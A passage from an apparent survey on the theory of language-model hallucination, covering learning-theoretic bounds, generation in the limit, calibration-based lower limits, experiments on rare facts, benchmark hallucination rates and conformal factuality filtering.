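An improper procedure can simply return a model that repeats a random training example. Because the source is truthful, this model never produces a false statement, even after a single training example and whatever the source's distribution. The procedure thus meets the uniform guarantee that no procedure could meet for question answering, because its model doesn't have to answer questions.

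A model that only repeats its training examples never produces anything new, so Wu and colleagues also require the model to be as informative as the source. They allow several measures of information. One is the probability of producing a statement that is not in the training data, which is the unseen mass for the source and zero for the repeating model. Another is Shannon entropy, which measures how varied a distribution is. A model that repeats 1,024 examples has an entropy of at most 10 bits, however varied the source.

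### Restricting which statements could be true

A procedure can safely generate new statements only if they are connected in some way to the statements it has seen. Suppose the training data consist of statements of the form "Water is liquid at x °C", all at normal pressure. The developer knows that the true ones cover a single range of temperatures, but not where the range begins or ends. If the training data include 12.4, 35.1 and 71.8 degrees, any range that fits them must include every temperature from 12.4 to 71.8. The model can therefore safely generate "Water is liquid at 50 °C", even if that statement is not in the training data. On average, at most 2/(n + 1) of the source's probability lies outside the span of n training examples. With 199 examples, this average is at most 1%, whichever temperatures the source favours.

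Wu and colleagues generalize this to any class of possible fact sets with a finite VC dimension, the condition that also made a uniform guarantee possible for classifiers. If d is the VC dimension, ε the hallucination rate and δ the probability of failure, the number of examples needed is at most of order

(d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε.

The resulting model is at least as informative as the source, whichever measure of information the developer chose.

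Their procedure keeps the fact sets in the class that contain all the training examples. It then returns the most informative model whose hallucination rate would be at most ε no matter which of these sets is the true one. Such a model always exists, because one that repeats the training data qualifies.

The procedure never discards the true fact set, because that set contains every training example. The returned model's hallucination rate is therefore at most ε however few the examples, and more examples only help make the model informative. With enough examples, the procedure has probably discarded every fact set that leaves out more than ε of the source's probability, just as a large sample rules out bad classifiers. The source is then among the models considered, so the returned model is at least as informative as the source. If the class contains a million possible fact sets, 1,682 examples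 are enough for a rate of 1% with 95% confidence, the same number as for a million classifiers.

Wu and colleagues also prove that, for the worst classes, every procedure needs at least on the order of d/ε examples. They consider 2d + 1 statements. One is certainly true, and so are exactly d of the others, but which d is unknown in advance. The source nearly always produces the certain truth, but with a small probability s it produces one of the d other truths at random. If there are at most d/(4s) training examples, then at least half of the time the data contain no more than half of those d truths. The unseen mass is then at least s/2.

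To produce new statements as often as the source does, the model must give at least this much probability to statements it has not seen. Each of these is false with probability at least 1/2. The expected hallucination rate is therefore at least 1/2 × s/2 × 1/2 = s/8. Setting s to 16ε makes this 2ε. It follows that d/(64ε) examples are too few for a rate below ε with a failure probability below ε. (The published proof puts the chance that an unseen statement is false at 3/4 or more. If the data have revealed k of the d truths, it is actually d/(2d − k), which is at most 2/3 here. The correction changes the constant but not the order d/ε.)

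Some classes with a large VC dimension are much easier. Suppose the developer already knows a huge body of truths and is unsure only about d further statements. The VC dimension is then d, but a model that samples only from the known truths never hallucinates and hardly ever repeats a training example.

### Judging statements and confining the model

Generating true statements can be much easier than classifying given statements as true or false. Suppose that exactly one statement in a huge collection is false, and nobody knows which. The class of possible fact sets then has a VC dimension of 1. A generator that picks uniformly from a million of the statements has a hallucination rate of at most one in a million. A classifier trained only on true statements can do much worse. If half of its test examples are the false statement and the other half are true statements absent from its training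 data, the training data give it no way to tell them apart.

*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) restates the exact condition under which a classifier can learn from true examples alone with a training-set size fixed in advance. The sets in the class, together with all their finite intersections, must have a finite VC dimension. In the example, an intersection can leave out any finite group of statements, so the VC dimension of the intersections is infinite and the example fails the condition. If the classifier must itself belong to the class, Ben-David and colleagues prove that a stricter condition applies, and that for some classes only procedures that make random choices succeed.

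Confining a generator to a given class of models can also make it hallucinate often, even when there are only two possible fact sets. In another example from Wu and colleagues, each fact set contains 100 statements, and the two sets share one. The class has two models, each of which picks uniformly from one of the sets. If the source only ever produces the shared statement, the training data are the same whichever set is true. A proper procedure must still return one of the two models, and in at least half of training runs that model is wrong 99% of the time. An improper procedure could avoid these errors by repeating only the shared statement.

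Wu and colleagues show that a proper procedure succeeds if the source is informative enough to rule out such cases. They also give a test that uses only the training data. The developer checks whether some model in the class would have a low hallucination rate on every fact set that contains all the examples. If so, that model is safe to use. The test assumes that the true fact set is in the developer's class, and the developer can disprove this assumption from the training data but never confirm it.

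They compare this class of fact sets to the reward model that developers train to score another model's outputs in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The comparison is loose because people who rate outputs mark some of them as bad, whereas the theorem uses only true examples and an assumption about which sets of facts are possible.

### Generating without a distribution

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study generation from examples that don't come from a probability distribution. In their model, a language is any infinite set of strings, such as the true statements on some subject. An opponent secretly chooses one language from a numbered list that the algorithm knows, then reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each one, the algorithm outputs a string that the opponent has not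 yet revealed. The algorithm gets no feedback on whether its outputs belong to the language. It generates in the limit if only finitely many of its outputs fall outside the language.

They prove that a single algorithm can do this for every countable collection of languages. Since there are only countably many programs, one such collection contains every infinite set of strings that a program can recognize. Running the algorithm on a computer, though, requires a program that can check whether any given string belongs to any given language in the collection.

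The result is surprising because naming the chosen language is often impossible, as Mark Gold showed in 1967. Suppose the list contains the set of all integers and, for each whole number s, the set of all integers from −s upwards. The opponent reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the algorithm guesses "all integers from 0 upwards". The algorithm must eventually guess this, or it would fail if that were the chosen language. The opponent then reveals −1 and resumes counting upwards until the algorithm guesses "all integers from −1 upwards", then does the same with −2, −3 and so on. This reveals every integer, so the chosen language is the set of all integers, and the algorithm guesses wrongly infinitely often. Generating is easy here, because the number after the largest one revealed so far always belongs to the language.

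For a general list, it isn't enough to generate from the first language that contains all the strings revealed so far. That language may contain the true one plus other strings, in which case no example will ever rule it out. Kleinberg and Mullainathan instead look for critical languages. A language is critical if it contains all the revealed strings and is a subset of every earlier language on the list that also contains them. Their algorithm outputs a new string from the last critical language it has found.

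For example, suppose the list contains the multiples of 3, all positive whole numbers, the even numbers and the multiples of 4, in that order, and the opponent has chosen the even numbers. The list is short enough for the algorithm to consider all of it from the start, and the algorithm outputs the smallest number it can.

| Numbers revealed | Languages still possible | Critical languages | Output |
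|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | All four | Multiples of 3 | 3 (wrong) |
| 12, 8 | Whole numbers, even numbers, multiples of 4 | All three | 4 (right) |
| 12, 8, 2 | Whole numbers, even numbers | Both | 4 (right) |

After the second number, the algorithm generates from the multiples of 4, which is the wrong language. Its output is still right, because every multiple of 4 is even.

The proof generalizes this observation. If a language comes before the true one on the list and doesn't contain all of it, the opponent must eventually reveal a string that the earlier language lacks. There are finitely many such languages, so the examples eventually rule them all out. From then on, the true language is critical. Any critical language further down the list is a subset of it, so the algorithm can safely generate from the last critical language. When the list is infinite, the algorithm considers one more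 language at each step, so it eventually reaches the true one.

*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) notes that the time of the last error can depend on the language and on the order in which the opponent reveals it, so the guarantee is non-uniform. *On Union-Closedness of Language Generation* (2025) describes two stronger guarantees, due to Li, Raman and Tewari. In one, the number of distinct examples needed depends only on the language, and in the other it is the same for every language in the collection.

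Kleinberg and Mullainathan also proved that the strongest of these guarantees holds for every finite collection. Some groups of languages in the collection may share only finitely many strings. Let M be the largest number of strings that any such group shares. After M + 1 distinct examples, the languages that contain all of them share more than M strings, so they must share infinitely many. The algorithm can generate from these shared strings without knowing which language is the true one.

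A similar result holds when the examples do come from a distribution. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, assume that the source gives some probability to every string in the true language and none to any other. For any countable collection of languages, the probability that training produces a generator that can make any errors at all falls exponentially with the number of examples. How quickly it falls depends on the source, so this guarantee is also non-uniform.

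### The conflict between validity and breadth

The algorithm for generation in the limit avoids errors by restricting its output, and may end up using an ever smaller part of the true language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a narrow range of outputs. They left open whether an algorithm could eventually produce only valid strings and still cover the whole language.

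The list of integer sets shows why this is difficult. Suppose the smallest number in the training data is −5. A model that can output −6 makes an error if the language starts at −5, but a model that can't output −6 lacks breadth if the language contains all the integers. If more examples include smaller numbers, the same problem arises at the new minimum.

Kalavasis and colleagues prove that this conflict arises for every collection whose languages no algorithm can identify in the limit. Their proof covers generators for which a program can decide whether the generator can output a given string. This includes any model that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, as current language models do.

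The proof shows that a generator with both properties would make identification possible. Such a generator can eventually produce every string of the true language that is not in the training data, and nothing else, so the generator and the training data together then determine which strings belong to the language. An algorithm could compare each language on the list with this information, checking more strings as the data grow, and name the first one that matches. Every wrong language ahead of the true one differs from it on some string, so the algorithm would eventually settle on the true language. But identification is impossible for these collections. Kalavasis and colleagues report that Charikar and Pabbaraju later found a collection for which no generator of any kind has both properties.

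This kind of breadth depends only on which strings a model can produce, whereas calibration also depends on how often it produces them. The impossibility result therefore doesn't establish how often a model with breadth hallucinates, and all of the model's false statements could be extremely rare.

Adding false examples removes the conflict. If the training data also contain strings from outside the language, labelled as false, an algorithm can identify any language on a countable list by naming the first one that fits all the labels. In the integer example, a single label marking −6 as false shows that the language starts at −5. Kalavasis and colleagues regard this as theoretical support for training models on human feedback. The support is limited because the theorem requires correct labels that eventually cover every string, whereas real feedback covers relatively few outputs and contains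 mistakes.

Knowing how the source picks its examples can also remove the conflict. In *PAC Learning to Sample*, Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026) consider a finite set of possible strings and a source that produces every true one equally often. The trained model must be within total variation distance ε of this source, so it must both avoid false strings and cover nearly all the true ones. The number of examples needed grows with the VC dimension of the class of possible fact sets, and a developer can fix that number in advance.

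A procedure can find the smallest fact set in the class that contains all the examples, and return a model that picks uniformly from it. With enough examples, this set probably contains at least 1 − ε of the true strings. It is no larger than the true fact set, so at most a share ε of its strings are false. The method works because, when all true strings are equally common, a string's absence from many examples is evidence that it is false. However, under a standard kind of cryptographic assumption, no fast procedure exists for some classes, even though it is easy to find a fact set that fits the data and to sample from any given fact set.

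### Collections too large to list

Generation in the limit can fail when the collection is uncountable, meaning too large for a numbered list. Such a collection always includes languages that no program can recognize. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies how often an algorithm has to err in these cases, measured as the share of steps at which its output is wrong as the number of steps goes to infinity. The opponent chooses the language and the order of the examples to cause as many errors as possible, so this share is not a probability.

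The worst case is the collection of all infinite sets of positive whole numbers. At each step, the opponent reveals a number larger than any that either side has mentioned. This leaves all the algorithm's earlier outputs out of the language, so they are all wrong. Like the no-free-lunch theorem for classifiers, this result depends on allowing every possible pattern.

For other collections, the algorithm errs infinitely often but more and more rarely. Panigrahi and colleagues construct one from a path that forks in two at every junction. The first junction holds one string, the two junctions after it hold two each, the four after those hold three each, and so on. A language is all the strings along one endless route. Once the opponent has revealed one string at a junction, the others there must be valid, so the algorithm can output them. But when the opponent reveals the last string at a junction,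 the algorithm has to guess which branch comes next, and the opponent can force an error by taking the other one. After 100 junctions there have been 5,050 steps and 100 errors, or about 2%. After 1,000 junctions the share is about 0.2%, and it continues to fall towards zero.

If every junction instead holds two strings, the opponent can force an error at every second step, and with three strings, at every third. Panigrahi and colleagues extend this to every error rate above 0 and up to 1 by adding strings that belong to only some of the languages. Each such rate is the lowest that any algorithm can achieve on some collection.

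They also consider breadth, the share of the true language that the algorithm eventually outputs. For countable collections, Kleinberg and Wei had shown that an algorithm can always cover at least half of the language while making only finitely many errors. No algorithm can guarantee more, because it is not allowed to output strings that the opponent has already revealed, and the opponent can reveal the other half first. For uncountable collections, the achievable share can be anything from zero to one half, and accepting more errors does not necessarily increase it. For any error rate above 0 and any share up to one half, there is a collection for which an algorithm can achieve both, but no algorithm can improve either one, no matter how much worse it does on the other.

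## Facts without a pattern, where the worst case occurs in practice

In the no-free-lunch argument, the right answers are chosen at random. This describes birthdays fairly well, though not grammar or arithmetic. Even if some dates were 10% more common than average, the best guess at a stranger's birthday would be right 0.30% of the time instead of 0.27%. Most people appear in few training documents or none, so the unseen mass can be large. Birthdays therefore come close to the worst case even when nobody chooses a distribution to defeat the procedure.

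*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) calls facts of this kind arbitrary, in contrast to systematic facts such as 572 < 120523, which follow from rules that a model can learn. One of its examples is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard can usefully suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a model that writes whole sentences like this one will mostly write false ones. People who eat the same lunch every day are an exception, because a model can learn their habits.

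Kalai and Vempala prove a lower limit on how often certain models hallucinate about arbitrary facts. The limit is close to the unseen mass, which a developer can estimate from the training data.

### Estimating the unseen mass

The Good–Turing estimate is the standard way to estimate the unseen mass, which is the probability that the next example contains a fact not in the sample. I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. It equals the share of examples whose fact occurs exactly once in the sample. If 200 of 1,000 examples have such a fact, the estimate is 20%, so about one in five further examples from the same source would contain a new fact.

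This works because an example removed at random from the sample is an ordinary draw from the source, just as the next example will be. Its fact is missing from the other 999 examples exactly when it occurs only once in the full sample, which happens 20% of the time. The share of examples whose fact occurs only once is therefore, on average, equal to the unseen mass after 999 examples. The 1,000th example lowers the expected unseen mass by at most 0.1 percentage points.

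Kalai and colleagues use results by McAllester and Ortiz to show that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate from N examples is within 1/N + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/N) of the unseen mass. At 95% confidence, this margin is about half a percentage point for a million examples and 16 points for 1,000.

The estimate assumes independent draws, but developers often remove duplicates from their training data. If they removed every repetition of a fact, each remaining fact would occur once and the estimate would be 100%, even if the data had missed very little. The estimate also applies only to the current training set. It doesn't show how fast the unseen mass would fall with more data, so it doesn't turn a non-uniform guarantee into a uniform one.

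### Why calibrated models hallucinate

Kalai and Vempala, like Wu and colleagues, consider a model that trains on true statements and then generates statements without a prompt. They assume that facts are sparse, meaning that false statements greatly outnumber true ones. They also assume that, after training, all statements outside the training data are equally likely to be true. The version of their theorem given here also assumes that these statements all have the same expected probability under the source.

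The theorem applies to any training procedure, but the limit depends on the model's calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. For a generative model, Kalai and Vempala group all the statements that the model produces with the same probability. The model is calibrated if the source's average probability for the statements in each group is the same as the model's. Miscalibration is the total variation distance between the model and a version of the source averaged within each group. For the theorem, they use groups of statements with similar probabilities instead of equal ones. A perfect copy of the source and a model that picks uniformly from all statements, true or false, are both calibrated.

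With n training documents, the following holds with probability at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / falsehoods) − 7/√n.

If 20% of the facts in a million documents occur only once and there are ten million falsehoods for every fact, a perfectly calibrated model hallucinates at least 19.3% of the time.

The source produces a statement outside the training data about 20% of the time, so a calibrated model has to do so about as often. Calibration lets the model shift some of this probability to training statements in the same group, but there are too few of them for this to make much difference. The model can't distinguish the true new statements from the false ones, and nearly all the new statements are false.

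Birthdays fit this version of the theorem badly. There are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the third term is 300/364, or 82 percentage points. Birthdays also break the assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true, because once the training data give Einstein's birthday, every other date for him is false. Kalai and Vempala relax this assumption to let an unseen statement be up to r times as likely to be true as the average, but this multiplies the third term by r and weakens the bound further.

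### From generating statements to judging them

A later argument, which Kalai and colleagues introduced in 2025, deals with birthdays much better. It compares generating valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid. The argument also appears in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 *Nature* article by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues.

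In the judging task, half of the test statements come from the source and are all valid. The other half are picked uniformly from the E possible errors. Any language model can act as the judge by accepting a statement if it would generate that statement with probability above 1/E, and rejecting it otherwise. If there are V valid statements, then

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ.

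Here the error rate is the chance that the model generates an error, and δ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the source assign to the accepted statements.

The proof starts with the errors that the judge wrongly accepts. Each one makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/E. The model therefore generates these errors at least twice as often as they appear in the test.

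The judge can also wrongly reject valid statements. Let b be the source's total probability for statements that the judge rejects. The source produces only valid statements, so these wrong rejections make up b/2 of the test. The model gives rejected statements a total probability of at least b − δ. At most V/E of this falls on valid statements, because there are at most V of them and each rejected statement has probability at most 1/E. The rest, at least b − δ − V/E, falls on errors. Adding this to the errors that the judge accepts gives the theorem.

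For example, suppose a source states the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, and the training data cover 800 of them. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. A model states each known birthday with probability 1/1,000 and spreads the remaining 20% of its probability evenly over all 365 dates for the other 200 people. Each of those statements has a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the judge accepts only the 800 known birthdays. Its only mistakes are rejecting the 200 true birthdays missing from the training data, which make up 10% of the test. By the theorem, the model's error rate is at least 2 × 10% − 1/364, or 19.7%, and its actual error rate is 19.9%.

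The term V/E is small for birthdays because there are many wrong dates. But when a question has only one wrong answer, the term is large enough to make the bound useless. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple choice.

The term δ measures miscalibration at a single threshold. A developer can estimate it by comparing how often training examples and generated statements exceed the threshold. Pretraining minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to text that the source produces. If δ is not zero, scaling the probabilities of all statements above the threshold by the same factor reduces this loss, so pretraining tends to make δ small if the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

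In the example, the model could avoid all errors by stating only the 800 known birthdays. But δ would then be 0.2, and the cross-entropy loss would be infinite, because the model would give zero probability to statements that the source makes 20% of the time.

### The result for facts seen once

The same theorem holds when the model answers questions. To apply it to arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues assume that the right answer to each question is picked uniformly at random and that "I don't know" is always valid. Let s be the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, leaving out replies of "I don't know", divided by the number of examples N. Let E now be the number of wrong answers to each question. With probability at least 99%,

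error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

As in the no-free-lunch proof, no procedure can predict the answers to unseen questions. For birthdays, the second term of the bound is only about half a percentage point. If s is 20% and N is a billion examples, a calibrated model errs at least 18.9% of the time. With a million examples, the third term is much larger, so the bound falls to 7.7%.

Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that nearly reaches this limit. It has memorized every answer in its training data. On other questions, it replies "I don't know" as often as the source does, and otherwise guesses uniformly. With a billion examples, its error rate is at most 20.0%. Adding abstentions to the training data doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the model learns how often the source abstains, not when the model lacks the answer.

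In the no-free-lunch theorem, models make errors because they have to answer every question. Here they can abstain, but calibration makes them guess.

### Which facts and models escape

The limit depends on the type of fact. Country capitals appear many times in any large collection of text, so s is close to zero and the theorem allows a model to be right about all of them. Kalai and colleagues observe that models rarely get capitals wrong. Kalai and Vempala expect most references to books and articles to appear several times too, since authors publicize their work.

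Models nevertheless often invent references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor models may be the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The reduction covers such cases too, because if no model of a given design can judge validity well, every calibrated model of that design makes errors. For example, a trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, so it can't use an earlier "she" or "he" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "was completely out of". If both are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time, however much data it has.

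More data also reduces the limit, even when a constant fraction of entities appear exactly once. Kalai and Vempala note that this often happens under power laws, however large the dataset. Their fraction is out of the distinct entities, whereas the Good–Turing estimate divides the number of entities seen once by the total number of examples. In the earlier power law with exponent 2, about half of the distinct questions in a large sample occur once, but the unseen mass still falls towards zero as the sample grows.

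A model can also avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. It can always reply "I don't know", or look up a fixed set of questions in a database, do arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise abstain. Kalai and colleagues therefore regard hallucinations as inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala also warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable.

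### Hallucination without calibration

Giving up calibration helps only if it stops the model from making new statements. Das and Srivastava (2026) prove this in *Innovation*, using Kalai and Vempala's assumptions that facts are sparse and that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. In their terms, a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside the training data. A model that hallucinates must innovate, because the training data contain only true statements.

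Conversely, a model that gives any probability to a statement outside its training data hallucinates with high probability. Suppose U statements are outside the training data and at most K of them are true. Any particular one is then true with probability at most K/U, so a model that gives it some probability hallucinates with probability at least 1 − K/U. With a million facts and a trillion unseen statements, the chance that the model doesn't hallucinate is at most one in a million. The probability of hallucinating is taken over which statements are true, given the training data.

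Das and Srivastava also bound the rate. If the model makes new statements with total probability g, then with probability at least 1 − δ its hallucination rate is at least

g × (1 − K/(δU)).

In this formula, δ is the chance that the bound fails, not a measure of calibration. If g = 10% and the other numbers stay the same, the hallucination rate is at least 9.999% with 99% confidence, which means that nearly everything new the model states is false.

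Another of their bounds holds with probability at least 1 − K/U and guarantees a hallucination rate of at least g/(K + 1). If the model spreads its probability over many new statements, most of them are false because there are only K facts. If it concentrates on one new statement, that one is almost certainly false. With a million facts, however, that minimum is only about one in ten million.

These bounds don't depend directly on the size of the training set, whereas the version of Kalai and Vempala's theorem with the same assumptions is uninformative here once there are more than about a million examples. Das and Srivastava conclude that more data alone can't eliminate hallucination once a model innovates. But more data may lead a training procedure to innovate less, since fewer facts remain unseen. Their bound linking innovation to the unseen mass is also weak. If 20% of the source's probability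 falls on unseen facts and there are a million facts, the bound guarantees only that a calibrated model innovates at least about once in five million statements.

Das and Srivastava's result depends on the assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. In the earlier example about water, the statement that water is liquid at 50 °C is an innovation, but the pattern makes it certain. The result therefore applies to birthdays but not to facts that a model can infer from others.

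### Experiments that vary how often facts appear

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tests the predicted link between rare facts and hallucination by controlling how often each fact appears in the training data. Miao and Kearns started with film records that list an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They repeated each record a random number of times and sampled 10,000 records from the result. They varied the share of records that occurred once by changing the distribution of repetitions.

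Miao and Kearns then trained bigram models, which choose each item using only the one before it. Such a model can start a record with one film and end it with the year of another in the same genre. As the share of records seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. Under the Kalai–Vempala bound, the rate can rise this slowly only if miscalibration rises too, and they found that it did.

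Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned two T5 and two GPT-2 models, which are small transformers, on invented biographies. Each biography included a name, birth date, home town, college, subject, job and employer. Each training set had 10,000 examples, and the share of biographies that appeared only once ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. When fewer biographies appeared only once, the models learned faster and hallucinated less.

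This doesn't prove that the unseen mass caused the difference, because the number of distinct biographies changed as well. With 99.8% seen once, there are almost 10,000. With 15.5% seen once, there are at most 5,775, because every other biography occurs at least twice. The models may therefore have hallucinated less partly because they had less to store, which Guo and Li showed matters for models of fixed size.

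Another experiment changed the calibration while holding constant the share of facts that were seen once. In some bigram models, giving extra weight to 312 of 5,000 training records halved the hallucination rate. For the smaller T5 model, with 27.65% of biographies seen once, Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the biographies ten times late in training. Hallucination fell by about 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same. Without the repetition, accuracy continued to improve slowly, but hallucination remained higher.

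Late repetition reduced hallucination in the T5 models but increased it in the GPT-2 models, which improved by 8–10% when the repetition came early. Repetition at both stages had little or no effect in any of the four models. Miscalibration alone is therefore not enough to reduce hallucination. Miao and Kearns think repetition works by making the model more confident about some facts, so it states them more often and makes fewer uncertain statements. That lowers the error rate when the model chooses what to state, but it doesn't give the model an answer about someone it has never seen. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may state the repeated facts too often.

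Das and Srivastava repeated the basic experiment with a similar set of 10,000 records. In their models, the share of new records and the share of false ones were exactly equal. They then trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked a human and four language models whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts that failed this test closely followed the share of new texts. But a text that doesn't read like a review is more likely to be gibberish than a plausible falsehood, so this second result is only weak evidence about hallucination.

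### What current measurements show

For leading models, the best evidence comes from tests of factual recall, such as SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues report scores for four models from late 2025, from which we can calculate how often each model was right, was wrong or gave no answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
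|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 86% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 48% |

If "I don't know" counts as a hallucination, Claude Opus 4.5 has the highest hallucination probability, at 63%. If it doesn't, Claude's probability is 30%, close to Gemini's 28% and well below the other two models'.

The last column uses the same measure as AA-Omniscience, a newer test of recall from the company Artificial Analysis. The test penalizes wrong guesses and reports accuracy separately from the hallucination rate (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post, quotes these hallucination rates from the test's leaderboard in June 2026: 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2. When DeepSeek's model didn't give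 the right answer, it admitted not knowing only about 6% of the time.

By November 2026, rates had fallen much further. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that figure for an unreleased Google model and calls it the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. Voss presents 4.2% as a share of all questions, but the test calculates the rate as a share of the questions the model didn't answer correctly. If the figure is right, the model answered at most 2.3% of all questions incorrectly and abstained on nearly all the others it couldn't answer.

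Such a low rate is consistent with the theorems, which allow a model to avoid errors by abstaining and so giving up calibration. A rate of 94% doesn't confirm them, because the test questions are not a random sample from the models' training data, and the share of wrong answers therefore need not match the unseen mass. A model may also have seen a fact and failed to store or recall it. A direct test would compare errors with how often each fact occurred in training, but as Das and Srivastava point out, the training data of commercial models are rarely available.

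Search changes which facts count as unseen. Das and Srivastava suggest treating a model and its search tool as one system whose observed data include everything the tool can find. A search could find the obituary with the retired teacher's birthday even if the training data didn't contain it, but it can't find a birthday that nobody has published. In an AI-generated summary of Google's FACTS benchmark from around the start of 2026, Hacks/Hackers report that search tools improved accuracy and that the best models got about a third of facts wrong.

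A model that finds the right document can still misreport it. Voss quotes July 2026 results from Vectara's simple summarization test, which gives the model the text it needs. Hallucination rates were 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 5% for a Mistral model and 7% for GPT 5.4. The unseen mass can't explain these errors, and Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why they must occur, since one can check a summary against its source and discard it if it is wrong.

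## Guarantees for every distribution when a model may abstain

A model that replies "I don't know" to every question has a hallucination probability of zero on every input distribution, provided that reply is always acceptable under the ground truth. It satisfies even reading (a), the most demanding of the three, without any training.

When a model may abstain, the difficulty is answering a useful share of the questions. Suppose we change the memorizing procedure so that its model replies "I don't know" to unseen questions instead of returning a blank. With clean training data, this model never hallucinates, regardless of the distribution or the number of examples. But it abstains on a share of questions equal to the unseen mass, and for any training-set size fixed in advance, some distributions make that share close to 1. The procedure therefore has a uniform guarantee against errors but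 only a non-uniform guarantee on the share of questions its model answers.

No procedure can do much better when the answers have no pattern. Suppose each question has one right answer, picked at random from p possible ones, and "I don't know" is also acceptable. If a share g of all questions are both unseen and answered, the model's average error is at least g(1 − 1/p). So if a procedure keeps its expected error below 1% for every ground truth, the unseen birthday questions it answers can make up at most about 1% of all questions, on average over the ground truths.

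A model can answer more questions when there are patterns to learn, but its developer then has to decide which answers to trust. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for deciding this, and its guarantee doesn't require knowing the distribution.

### A guarantee from ranks

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who wants to tell patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. A trained model predicts a single number, and the doctor wants to turn it into a range that will probably contain the true result.

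To find the width of the range, the doctor tests the model on patients who were not in its training data, called the calibration examples. (This has little to do with calibration in the earlier sense of matching probabilities to frequencies.) Each patient's score is the distance between the model's prediction and the actual result. Suppose there are 99 scores and the doctor wants the range to be wrong at most 10% of the time. The right choice is the 90th smallest score. If that is 6 mmHg and the model predicts a drop of 12 mmHg for a new patient, the doctor announces a drop of 6 to 18 mmHg.

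The proof assumes only that the 99 calibration patients and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from any single distribution are exchangeable. If no two scores are equal, exchangeability implies that the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The new score is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which happens with probability 90%.

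With n calibration examples and a target error of α, the method uses the score whose rank is

(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The range then contains the true result with probability at least 1 − α. Without ties, this probability exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1). The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but the model's large errors make the ranges wide. If the required rank is greater than n, no calibration score is large enough and the range has to include every possible value. Avoiding this requires at least 99 calibration examples for an error target of 1% and at least 999,999 for a target of one in a million.

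These numbers are the same for every distribution. However, the 10% in the example is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new patients. For a particular set of 99 patients, the error rate typically differs from 10% by about three percentage points. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proves that with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate for the calibration set at hand is at most

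α + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With 1,000 calibration examples and 95% confidence, the second term is 3.9 percentage points. A developer who wants an error rate of at most 10% should therefore run the method with a target of 6.1%.

This is the kind of uniform guarantee that reading (b) requires. It is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem because the theorem applies to methods that must give a single answer to every question, while this method can return a range too wide to be useful.

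### Removing uncertain claims from an answer

A language model's user wants one answer, not a huge set of possible texts. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) solve this problem by making the answer less specific. They have GPT-4 split its answer into separate claims, remove the least certain ones, and merge the rest into a new answer. If no claims remain, the model has abstained.

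Their best practical measure of certainty comes from asking GPT-4 the same question five more times and counting how many of the new answers contain each claim. Suppose an answer about Marie Curie claims that she was born in Warsaw (5 of 5), won two Nobel Prizes (5), taught at the Sorbonne (4), had three children (2) and was born on 7 November (1). The claim about three children is false, because she had two. Keeping only claims with a count of at least 3 removes both that claim and the true one about her birthday.

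For this answer, 3 is the lowest safe threshold, meaning the lowest that leaves no false claims. People check every claim in the answers to a set of calibration questions to find each answer's lowest safe threshold. With 99 questions and a 10% target, the developer uses the 90th smallest of these thresholds for all new answers. By the argument about ranks, a new answer's lowest safe threshold is no higher than this with probability at least 90%, in which case every claim left in the answer is true.

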